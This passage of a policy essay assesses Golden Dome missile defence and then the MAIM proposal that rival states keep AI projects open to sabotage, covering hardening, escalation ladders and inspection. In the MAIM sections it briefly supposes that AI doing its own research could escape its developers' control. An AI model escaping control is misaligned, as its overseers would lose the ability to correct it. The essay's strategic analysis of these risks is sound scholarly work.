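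He also rejects the claim that defences are destabilising. If stability means that neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, he argues, defences are stabilising because they make an enemy's strike less effective. But a shield also gives its owner less reason not to strike first, because it reduces the damage the owner would suffer in retaliation.

Peters replies that the United States could have carried out a successful first strike on the Soviet Union during the first fifteen years of the Cold War but chose not to, and that it did not attack China in the early 1960s either. This is good evidence that governments do not start nuclear wars just because they can, but much weaker evidence that their rivals feel safe. The Soviet Union went on to build thousands of warheads, and the wish to escape American superiority explains many of them at least as well as ambition does.

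Peters's doubts about an arms race are more persuasive. Russia and China were adding long-range missiles before Trump announced Golden Dome, and any money they spend on beating a shield can't go to their other military needs. Russia has to replace its losses in Ukraine, and China would need ships and aircraft to take Taiwan. The United States faces the same choice, however, and Peters wants it to buy more ships, planes and munitions as well as a shield.

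### The Heritage games

Between November 2004 and January 2005, the Heritage Foundation tried to test the effect of several rivals by running games with seven nuclear-armed players, modelled on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Taiwan and the two Koreas. *Nuclear Games* (Spring, 2008) reports that wider defences were accompanied by fewer threats, less hostility and more disarmament.

In the game, guns represented missiles. The American and Russian players had 200 shots each, and the others had 15 each. In every round, players could draw, hide, aim or fire their weapons, put them away or give them up. They also chose an attitude towards each other player, from hostile to allied. The American player could put on a bulletproof vest, which stood for a limited missile shield, and could give vests to others. The organisers ran the game four times, each time under a different rule.

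| Who could have defences | Outcome | Hostile attitudes among the players |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | War | Between 2 and 4 |
| The United States only | War that killed every other player and badly wounded the United States | 5 or 6 for seven rounds, then up to 19 |
| Other chosen players, but not the United States | No war | Fell from 6 to 3 by the fifth round |
| The United States and other chosen players | No war | Only China and Taiwan stayed hostile throughout |

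Spring thinks vests helped because the American player could use them to reassure allies and persuade others to disarm. They also made cautious players less reliant on threats. This is plausible, and a two-player model could not have shown it.

Still, with only four games, chance or a single rash player could account for the difference between them. Spring also managed the games, and he could forbid moves that did not fit a player's assigned character or that he thought disrupted the test of the hypothesis. The American player's character was cautious and unlikely to use force unless provoked, so the games largely ruled out a first strike from behind the shield, which is what a rival fears most about one. The number of shots never changed, which also ruled out an arms race.

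The worst war in the games came when only the United States had missile defence. Spring blames miscalculations by an alliance of the North Korean, Chinese and Russian players, and found no sign that the American defence prompted them. He may be right, but the peaceful games may also have had causes other than missile defence. If the results support missile defence, they support sharing it widely, in one game even with aggressive players, because defending only the American homeland did no better than having no defence.

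### Why rivals may react to a shield that fails

Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, think Golden Dome will fail and make war more likely. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), they point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades. The successful intercepts so far were in tests, and in their view no system has yet shown that it can stop even one long-range missile in the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

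Their second article, in War on the Rocks, applies McNamara's worry about worst-case planning to Golden Dome. Even if the shield does not work, rivals will respond to what they think it might become, and a programme with hundreds of billions of dollars and the aim of stopping every missile might improve a great deal. Russia and China could build weapons that fly around the defences, or add warheads that would still exist if the shield failed.

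Lamb and Grego say the weapons Putin announced in 2018 were a direct response to earlier American defences. The evidence for that is mixed, but their general point does not depend on it.

The secrecy around Golden Dome makes such guesses harder. In December 2025 Angus King, a senator who helps oversee missile defence, said he did not know which parts of the country the system would protect. Guetlein has described a modest first stage, but the presidential order sets much larger aims, and a cautious foreign planner would prepare for those.

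CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* reports that Moscow has called Golden Dome a "very destabilizing initiative" and that Beijing says it would turn space into a war zone. It adds that both have been expanding their nuclear forces for years. Peters thinks their complaints are partly for show, because they are building defences too. A government can easily protest in public without being afraid, so the protests alone cannot establish whether the fear is real.

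Interceptors in orbit give a rival another reason to act early. Lamb and Grego warn that these interceptors could destroy satellites as well as missiles, and that Russia or China might shoot them down while the United States was still deploying them. The danger would then begin before the shield worked. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. A rival could reasonably see that, combined with a shield against any missiles that survive, as preparation for a first strike.

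### Seconds to decide

An interceptor in orbit has to reach a missile before its engines stop and its warheads separate. Lamb and Grego calculate that the defence could not confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after the missile's launch. For most of today's long-range missiles, that leaves the interceptor 45 to 75 seconds to get there.

The longer officers take to decide, the less time an interceptor has to reach its target. Suppose an interceptor averages five kilometres a second and has 60 seconds left, so it can reach a missile 300 kilometres away. If officers take ten of those seconds to decide, its reach falls to 250 kilometres. The area it can cover shrinks by about 30 per cent, and the United States would need over 40 per cent more interceptors to cover the same ground.

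A missile from a submarine could hit an American city after burning for about 100 seconds, which leaves the interceptor 25 seconds to reach it. Lamb and Grego consider an interception in that time practically impossible. Rivals could also build missiles that burn for as little as 50 seconds, so that the engines would stop before the defence was ready to fire.

Time pressure would push the United States to let computers fire the interceptors, or to give officers advance permission to fire them. Lamb and Grego fear that crises would become faster and more prone to mistakes. Mistakenly firing an interceptor is much less dangerous than mistakenly firing a nuclear missile, and in peacetime the two governments could probably resolve the matter. But in a crisis, an interceptor that hit a Russian space rocket or test missile might look like the start of an attack.

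### Defending less

A country can build a defense more limited than a full national shield. It can protect only what it needs to retaliate, or it can cover the whole country but stop only small attacks.

Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes the first. His "Golden Zones" would be point defences around early-warning sites, national leaders, submarine ports and a few civilian targets such as dams and refineries. He would rule out interceptors in space. In his view, the zones would give a president more time to think in a crisis and would do much less to weaken Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. They would also cost less, and would work best against cruise missiles and gliding weapons, which arrive more slowly than ordinary warheads.

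Panda leaves out the 450 missile silos because he thinks the United States can rely on launching its missiles before an attack lands. That saves money, but leaders would still be under pressure to decide within minutes, which protecting the weapons is supposed to prevent. Silos are also the best targets for an imperfect defence to protect, because a warhead that gets through usually destroys one missile, while one that reaches a port destroys every submarine there. Panda admits that point defences would struggle against warheads from intercontinental missiles, which arrive at more than 22 times the speed of sound, so ports and leaders would remain exposed to the most dangerous attack.

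The second choice is more ambitious than it sounds because of the attacks it would have to stop. Lamb and Grego list some of the cases supporters have in mind.

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | 1 | 5 to 10 |
| Limited Russian or Chinese strike to coerce the United States | 12 | 60 |
| Unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 |
| North Korea's full force, perhaps soon | 20 | Several on each missile |

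A shield able to stop 100 warheads would cover most of these. But China has about 620 warheads, and if an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, the shield could stop the remaining 62. After a similar strike, Russia would have about 180 left, and 80 would land. So a shield that is limited against Russia would be close to complete against China. Steve Fetter's calculations suggest that it might stop considerably more than 100 warheads if they arrived in a scattered retaliatory strike.

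Few people argue that the United States should stay vulnerable to North Korea for the sake of stability. But a shield against North Korea, like McNamara's light shield of 1967, would also affect a larger rival. China could more easily accept a shield with few interceptors, kept where they could not easily reach Chinese missiles, though geography makes such placement hard.

### Would a rival believe the limits?

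A promise to keep missile defences limited gives a rival little assurance by itself. The American policy of limited defence lasted from 1999 until a president reversed it by order in 2025, and even the ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal at six months' notice. A rival would look instead at how long the United States would need to expand its defences, and whether the expansion could be detected in time to respond.

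Short-range interceptors at fixed sites pass this test fairly well. Satellites can count the launchers, and an interceptor beside a radar in Alaska cannot protect Chicago. Interceptors in orbit do badly because they circle the earth, so a rival cannot tell which places they are meant to defend. This is the best reason for Panda's ban on them.

His plan also has a weakness. It keeps a large network of satellites to track missiles, partly to guide the interceptors. If those satellites can replace the large radars that the ABM Treaty limited, a country could expand its shield by adding interceptors alone, and its rivals would have much less notice. Banning the satellites would be unwise because they also give early warning of an attack, which helps a government avoid a mistaken launch. Limits would have to apply to the interceptors, and inspectors might have to count those in storage as well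 as those at launch sites.

Rivals have some time to respond to Golden Dome, because its orbiting interceptors have not yet flown and its second stage is nine years away. Russia can put spare warheads on its missiles fairly quickly, so it can wait to see what Congress funds. China has far fewer spare warheads and would have to make new ones, so it has more reason to start before it knows how large the shield will be.

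## Should states leave their AI projects open to sabotage?

Engineers do not know how to build a shield that would stop a full Russian attack, but a country with a long lead in artificial intelligence might find a way. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper about how rivals would react to such a lead. The three expect governments to sabotage any foreign AI project that threatens to make its owner dominant, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. The paper cites the ABM Treaty and proposes that states reach understandings not to "harden" their AI projects, or protect them so well that a rival could no longer disable them.

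There is a sound argument for such an understanding, because a government that expects a rival's project to become invulnerable has a reason to attack it early. But MAIM leaves the capability that the two sides are competing over open to sabotage. Each side would also have to judge from abroad when the other had gone too far.

### Why a lead in AI would alarm a rival

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it would in effect have an enormous staff of superhuman scientists and engineers. In September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the paper's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It lists some of the "superweapons" such a staff might invent, including advanced missile defences, new drones and highly destructive cyberweapons.

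Missile defence shows why a rival's lead in AI would frighten a nuclear power. A partial shield would still let through many warheads launched from submarines, but a country with a nearly perfect one could attack without fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think any one weapon matters less than the leader's ability to keep inventing weapons faster than anyone else. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

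The lead might also grow very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI systems to start doing AI research on their own, with each generation designing the next, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a country with a six-month head start would complete five years' worth of research before its rival began. The size of this gap matters more than any fixed level of ability, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power.

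Rivals would have another reason to worry if the leading country lost control of its AI. Humans would supervise very little of a recursion, so the people who started one might not be able to control the AI it produced. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned by such a loss of control.

### Why sabotage looks easy

The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Their data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", and thought powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but they would rather put the time and money into the AI race.

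The sabotage could range from covert interference with a project to an open attack on its buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to arrange these options in an "escalation ladder", starting with the mildest, so that the target can stop before the attacks get worse.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains how this is supposed to produce a stable standoff. Suppose, for example, that the United States is ahead. China would rather risk a war than let the United States dominate it, so it threatens sabotage. The United States would rather slow down than fight China, so it negotiates. Both countries then limit their AI projects, and neither gets the decisive lead that the other fears.

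Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. A commenter defending the paper below their essay distinguishes the fact that states can cripple each other's projects from the policy of preserving that ability as the technology changes. Under that policy, states might agree to keep their computing power in a few large sites and leave those sites unhardened. A state might also threaten to disable a rival's large underground data centres while they are still under construction. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that such a standoff will last some years, until governments can check one another's projects more reliably.

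### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The 1972 treaty left cities exposed, while each side's retaliatory weapons stayed safe enough to survive an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of this arrangement. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to carry one out.

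A data centre under MAIM is in some ways like a missile in an open field. The rival fears what it could do and can destroy it easily today, but perhaps not next year. Cold War strategists tried to get rid of such targets because they tempt both sides to act quickly.

The comparison is not exact, as a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out. A country that loses its missiles cannot retaliate, but one that loses a data centre still has the spies, hackers and missiles it needs to disable the other side's. So neither side has to attack first to save its own ability to sabotage, and the pressure to act comes instead from the progress of the other side's project.

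An AI project is like a half-built missile shield, since finishing it could end a rival's ability to deter an attack. The ABM Treaty's radar limits gave a country years to respond to a half-built shield by adding warheads. A government watching a rival approach superintelligence may have no equally peaceful response unless it can catch up. Otherwise it must attack the project or live with the result. Paul Nitze's warning that fragile defences make tempting targets applies to fragile AI projects too.

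Wildeford and Delaney also discussed seven conditions that they thought make nuclear deterrence work. They doubted that AI projects met any of them.

| Condition in nuclear deterrence | Their judgement of AI |
|---|---|
| The act that triggers a response is unmistakable | It is unclear which advance should trigger one |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A rival may hide its project, or its abilities may be hard to judge |
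| The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker disguise itself |
| The ability to retaliate survives an attack | Nobody knows |
| Retaliation is almost certain to work | A damaged project may restart elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under their owner's control | An advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM works by pre-emption, since a state disables a project it sees as an imminent threat without waiting for an attack. It therefore needs no second-strike capability. It also does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because the risk of losing a project can deter its owner whoever might sabotage it. They add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions have often looked shaky.

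Hendrycks and Khoja are right that several of the seven conditions concern retaliation and matter little here. But pre-emption is harder in other ways. A government that plans to retaliate only has to recognise an attack, while one that plans to pre-empt has to predict what a rival's research will lead to, early enough to stop it. Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, but engineers whose equipment fails for no obvious reason may blame a fault and start again.

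### The reward for acting early

Hardening makes the timing of sabotage worse, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has probability *q* of giving the rival a decisive lead. The government can sabotage the project now or wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous. The rival's lead would do the government 100 units of harm, and any act of sabotage would do it 20, because the victim may retaliate.

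An attempt today has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the expected loss is:

acting now = 20 + (*q* × 20% × 100) = 20 + 20*q*

If the government waits, it has to pay for sabotage only if the project proves dangerous. When the chance of success stays at 80 per cent, the expected loss is:

waiting, no hardening = *q* × (20 + 20% × 100) = 40*q*

This is never more than the loss from acting now, so the government can afford to wait. If hardening will reduce the chance of success to 30 per cent, the result changes:

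waiting, with hardening = *q* × (20 + 70% × 100) = 90*q*

Attacking now is then better whenever *q* is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. A government that put the danger at 40 per cent would expect to lose 28 by attacking now and 36 by waiting. Without the hardening, it would expect to lose only 16 by waiting.

The table shows how likely the danger has to be before an early attack becomes the better choice.

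| Cost of sabotage to the attacker | Chance of success stays at 80% | Falls to 60% | Falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Waiting is always better | 20% | 9% |
| 20 | Waiting is always better | 50% | 29% |
| 40 | Waiting is always better | 67% | 50% |

Cheap, covert sabotage is the most tempting kind. If it costs the attacker only 5, a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous project is enough to justify attacking before the hardening is finished. (If sabotage costs 40 and hardening cuts its chance of success to 30 per cent, a government that had waited would not bother to attack at all, since the likely benefit would be smaller than the cost.)

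These figures support a pact against hardening. If both governments could be sure that sabotage would still work next year, neither would need to attack this year based on a guess. The pact would give a worried government time to wait for better evidence, as the treaty's radar limits did for missile defence.

The pact would be fragile, however, because each side must believe that the other will keep it. In the case where sabotage costs 20, suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is hardening in secret. It should then attack early if it puts the danger from the project above 67 per cent. If it thinks the chance of secret hardening is 50 per cent, that threshold falls to 44 per cent. Cheating is also tempting, because hardening raises a project's chance of surviving sabotage from 20 per cent to 70 per cent.

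Cheating would be hard to define. The ABM Treaty limited launchers and radars that had few other uses and that satellites could count. But an AI company might keep spare copies of its work, add a second site or tighten its network security for ordinary business reasons, and any of these would make sabotage harder.

"Superintelligence Strategy" faces this difficulty itself, because it also calls for better protection of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI, to stop terrorists and other thieves from stealing them. Some of that protection need not interfere with MAIM, because guarding a file against copying is different from guarding a building against attack. Companies could also aim to keep out criminal gangs while accepting that a major state might still get in. But checking staff and isolating computers would obstruct a state's saboteurs as well as a gang's thieves.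 The comment defending the paper notes that theft can also serve the purpose of sabotage, because a country that steals its rival's model narrows the gap between them.

Even if neither hardens its AI projects, two rivals may sabotage each other when both would do better by leaving each other alone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the American and Chinese race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does. In the paper's simplest version, the two countries meet only once, and both choose sabotage although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Later versions add repeated meetings, sudden "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes.

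### Could a government tell when to act?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), offered early criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's later summary, they doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They expected each side to watch the other with something close to paranoia, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A guest commentator in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, also argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the paper admits.

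Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could hide its AI equipment by spreading the work over many sites or putting it underground. Other states would also have difficulty judging what the AI can do. David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the developers themselves cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training is over. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same predictions with much less information.

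Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence and say the problem would exist without MAIM. Spies would still watch foreign AI projects, and military hackers would still prepare to attack them. The threat of sabotage could persuade governments to accept inspection, which would give everyone better information.

Abecassis thought this was circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it has to make a believable threat before its rival will allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and build up from there. This partly answers him, since a spy may learn enough to detect a huge project. But espionage is less helpful if the danger depends on what a model can do, and a rough early warning could lead to a premature attack.

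The critics also asked what the spies should look for. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious threshold, the launch of a missile. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the equivalent for AI, particularly a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. Abecassis replied that AI takes over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

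He also worried that a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja describe his scenario as lasting days or weeks, but say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that proves too optimistic, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold. Abecassis preferred an earlier threshold from the start, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A rival could see those more easily, but the limits would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

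Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably".

Vague thresholds can deter, but in the generals' case everyone would know afterwards that something terrible had happened, such as a cyberattack that blacked out half of the United States. With AI, two governments could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether it was running a recursion. In court, a judge also decides what is reasonable, but two rival states would have to settle it between themselves.

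Mazarr thinks the threshold may not exist. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to turn them into products. If he is right, governments will never find a clear moment to attack, but they will also have much less reason to, because no single step will make a rival dominant.

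### Would sabotage start a war?

Rehman and his colleagues did not find the threat believable. By Mazarr's account, they thought neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The strength of this RAND objection depends largely on how many targets there are. The comment defending MAIM describes a world with only a few frontier data centres, and a state could delay the most advanced project without destroying a whole industry. The objection becomes stronger if companies spread their work across more sites.

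Even a successful attack could bring a terrible response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to accept the risk of American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of nuclear threat to show that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. If such threats do deter attacks on American infrastructure, they might also deter attacks on American data centres.

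Few people today would regard building an AI as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to see a bid for total dominance that way, and to see sabotage as self-defence. They observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

The case of Iran shows that states do attack foreign projects they fear. But unlike Iran, China and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. The two sides may also disagree about which of them is the aggressor. A government that believes its data centre is a lawful business will probably see an attack on it as the start of a war, whatever the attacker calls it.

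The escalation ladder is meant to prevent this by starting with small attacks. Abecassis accepted that it might help, because a government could show its determination step by step. But starting small would also give the target time to strengthen its defences. A government that thought its chances of successful sabotage would fall from 80 to 30 per cent in that time might skip the small attacks.

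### Is losing the project enough of a punishment?

Deterrence usually works by making an action worse for a state than giving it up. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that ignores the threat of MAIM loses at most its AI programme, which it would have given up anyway if deterred. The state may as well go ahead and hope that the sabotage fails.

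An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. If success is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and a rival's sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, racing has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. Stopping is worth nothing, so the government races. Without further punishment, sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If the government hardens the project so that sabotage works only 30 per cent of the time, the expected value of racing rises to 70 − 10 = 60.

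Abecassis explained this by distinguishing denial, which deters an action by making it likely to fail, from punishment, which deters it by threatening harm in response even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but he doubted that sabotage could do much to make an AI project fail. Developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it might have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both but stopped neither. He acknowledged that these exercises were a small sample.

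If sabotage only causes delay, a government has less to gain from acting early, because the rival can rebuild in a hardened site. But the threat of sabotage is also weaker. Abecassis expected a government in that position to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make the threat stronger and a wider war more likely. But he thought a cautious leader might decide not to race because of a high risk of failure, even when racing had the better average result.

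Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival will have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If other states concentrate their threats on recursion, the rival may develop AI in a less dangerous way. If the rival hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate, other states will have good evidence of its hostile intentions and can consider "sober next steps".

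The first two benefits are plausible, but they would slow and steer a race rather than prevent one. The claim about hostile intentions is less convincing. A government that wants to dominate its rivals would harden its projects, but so would one whose rivals had just threatened to sabotage them. Hardening is therefore weak evidence of hostile intentions, yet under MAIM rivals might treat it as grounds for a more serious attack.

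### Protecting the projects instead

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. This would leave the US a chance of winning the race. They admit that the approach is risky, but do not think it is clearly riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination on thresholds. The comment defending the paper calls the promise of retaliation "effective hardening", because it could protect a data centre without changing the building.

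Two RAND proposals use protection for a different purpose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws inspiration from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, a stage before superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering its enemies' new military uses of AI. Their strategy is meant to help the country avoid a disaster however the AI race turns out, not to win the race or slow it down.

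Under Mazarr's plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare power grids, hospitals and other services to keep working through an attack. Mazarr wants any attacker to know that the victim could still retaliate by some means.

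Both proposals draw on a Cold War lesson that MAIM leaves out, the value of being able to absorb an attack and wait. A government whose AI industry could survive sabotage would have less reason to panic over a suspicious failure. But hardening an AI project also protects whatever its owner intends to do with it. A missile submarine can retaliate without making the other side's submarines useless, but a superintelligent AI might find a way to make them useless. RAND's approach is therefore safest if AI advances gradually, as Mazarr expects, and most dangerous if Hendrycks is right that one country could leap far ahead.

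In the calculation above, hardening provokes an early attack only when the rival thinks the project is fairly likely to be dangerous. At a probability of 10 per cent, the rival would lose 22 by attacking and 9 by waiting, so it would let the hardening go ahead. At 40 per cent, it would attack. A country that wants to protect its AI projects should therefore do so well before anyone believes they are close to superintelligence, although that is when companies have the least reason to pay for protection.

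Governments could also protect their nuclear forces and leave the question of AI projects open. Wildeford and Delaney think a country behind in AI could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. A rival's lead would then be less frightening. If the loss from that lead fell from 100 to 40 in the same calculation, a government facing a hardened project would have to put the danger at about 63 per cent, instead of 29 per cent, before an early attack made sense. Protecting submarines also doesn't bring a country closer to superintelligence, as hardening a data centre does.

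## Can inspection replace vulnerability between rival AI programmes?

A government that can look inside a rival's AI project may find that it has no reason to attack. Inspection could therefore partly replace sabotage under MAIM, the proposal to keep AI projects easy to disable, without leaving data centres exposed. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a project isn't dangerous may also see enough to attack or copy it. Researchers have proposed machines that would inspect projects and report only a verdict, but governments and AI companies have so far offered much less.

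### Open to harm, open to view

An AI project is vulnerable if a rival can disable it or punish its owner, and transparent if a rival can find out what it is doing. A data centre in a bunker could be protected from bombs but open to inspectors, while a secret project in an unguarded building would be exposed to bombs but closed to inspectors.

| | The rival can see what the project is doing | The rival cannot see |
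|---|---|---|
| The rival can stop it | It can wait for evidence before acting | It has to guess, and may attack a harmless project |
| The rival cannot stop it | It can relax if the project is harmless, and must find another response if not | It has to trust the owner |

MAIM is a standoff based on sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judged that such a standoff stays stable only if rivals can both see each other's projects well and disrupt them. They thought both conditions probably held while the most advanced training needed many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They left open the question of how rivals might move from such a standoff to an agreement with inspections.

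Vulnerability is hard to create deliberately. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers leaving American AI vulnerable in order to reassure China. This would work only if Chinese leaders believed they could do enough damage to restrain the United States. The American AI industry is large, mostly privately owned and has plenty of spare capacity, so the government would struggle to make it that vulnerable.

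Inspection requires AI companies to share information instead of staying vulnerable. But a government that caught its rival breaking an AI agreement would still need a way to respond, such as restarting its own programme, or the discovery would be of little use.

### Proof and security

Inspectors often learn about more than the weapons they are looking for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors searching Iraq for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also guarded him, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had also placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

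Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the Iraq case to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though limits would save both sides money. They think the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if thorough inspections had not endangered Saddam. The war had several causes, so this is a bold claim, but the case does show that a state may refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons.

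In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to check. The chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. But the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if:

lowest chance of detection that deters cheating ≤ highest chance of detection that the inspected state can safely allow

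Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs a state 8 and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone can respond. Success would leave the state 80 better off than keeping the agreement, and getting caught first would cost it 20. If *d* is the chance of detection, then:

expected gain from cheating = (20% × 80) − 8 − (80% × *d* × 20) = 8 − 16*d*

Cheating stops paying once *d* reaches 50 per cent.

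The inspecting state values the agreement at 60 and an attack at 40. Its own satellites and spies give it a 20 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Each further ten percentage points requires inspections that also expose secrets, which raise the value of an attack by 5. At 50 per cent detection, an attack is worth 55, so the inspecting state still prefers the agreement, and both sides can accept anything from 50 to 60 per cent. If each ten points instead added 10, an attack would be worth 70 at 50 per cent detection, and no level of inspection would suit both sides.

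The more a side could gain by cheating, the more likely inspectors must be to catch it. If successful cheating were worth 100 instead of 80, the chance of detection would have to reach 75 per cent. The gain from being the only side to reach superintelligence might be enormous. But Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked, however large the gain. Much of the research on AI inspection is aimed at finding methods that reveal little else.

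Their result assumes that the inspecting state can react before much cheating succeeds. That assumption was reasonable for battleships and radars, but it may fail for AI if a project can go from a small breach to a decisive lead within weeks.

### Why radars were easier to check

Satellites could find a large ABM radar years before it was ready, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that the arms talks of the early 1970s succeeded, where a similar American proposal had failed in 1964, because satellites had improved. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked the same way, since spies could easily spot a battleship under construction. The same governments could not agree to limit military aircraft, partly because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

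AI is more like the aircraft. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or what a finished model can do. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine the general problem of limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. In their chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy. An inspector would have to study algorithms, training data and how people use the system, all of which may hold commercial and military secrets.

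Theft is also a greater danger than it was with missiles, because a foreign inspector could take a model by copying its weights.

States could limit something easier to see. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for civilian life. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on the total number of advanced chips, which governments could enforce by tracking them from the factory to the data centre. This would be less drastic than banning cars, but it would still hold back useful work. Better algorithms would also let each country do more with the chips it had.

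Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form a "cartel" that requires military AI to use distinctive hardware or carry other markers, so that rivals can tell it apart from civilian AI. They would not try to limit AI itself. The markers might help rivals count autonomous weapons, but they would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

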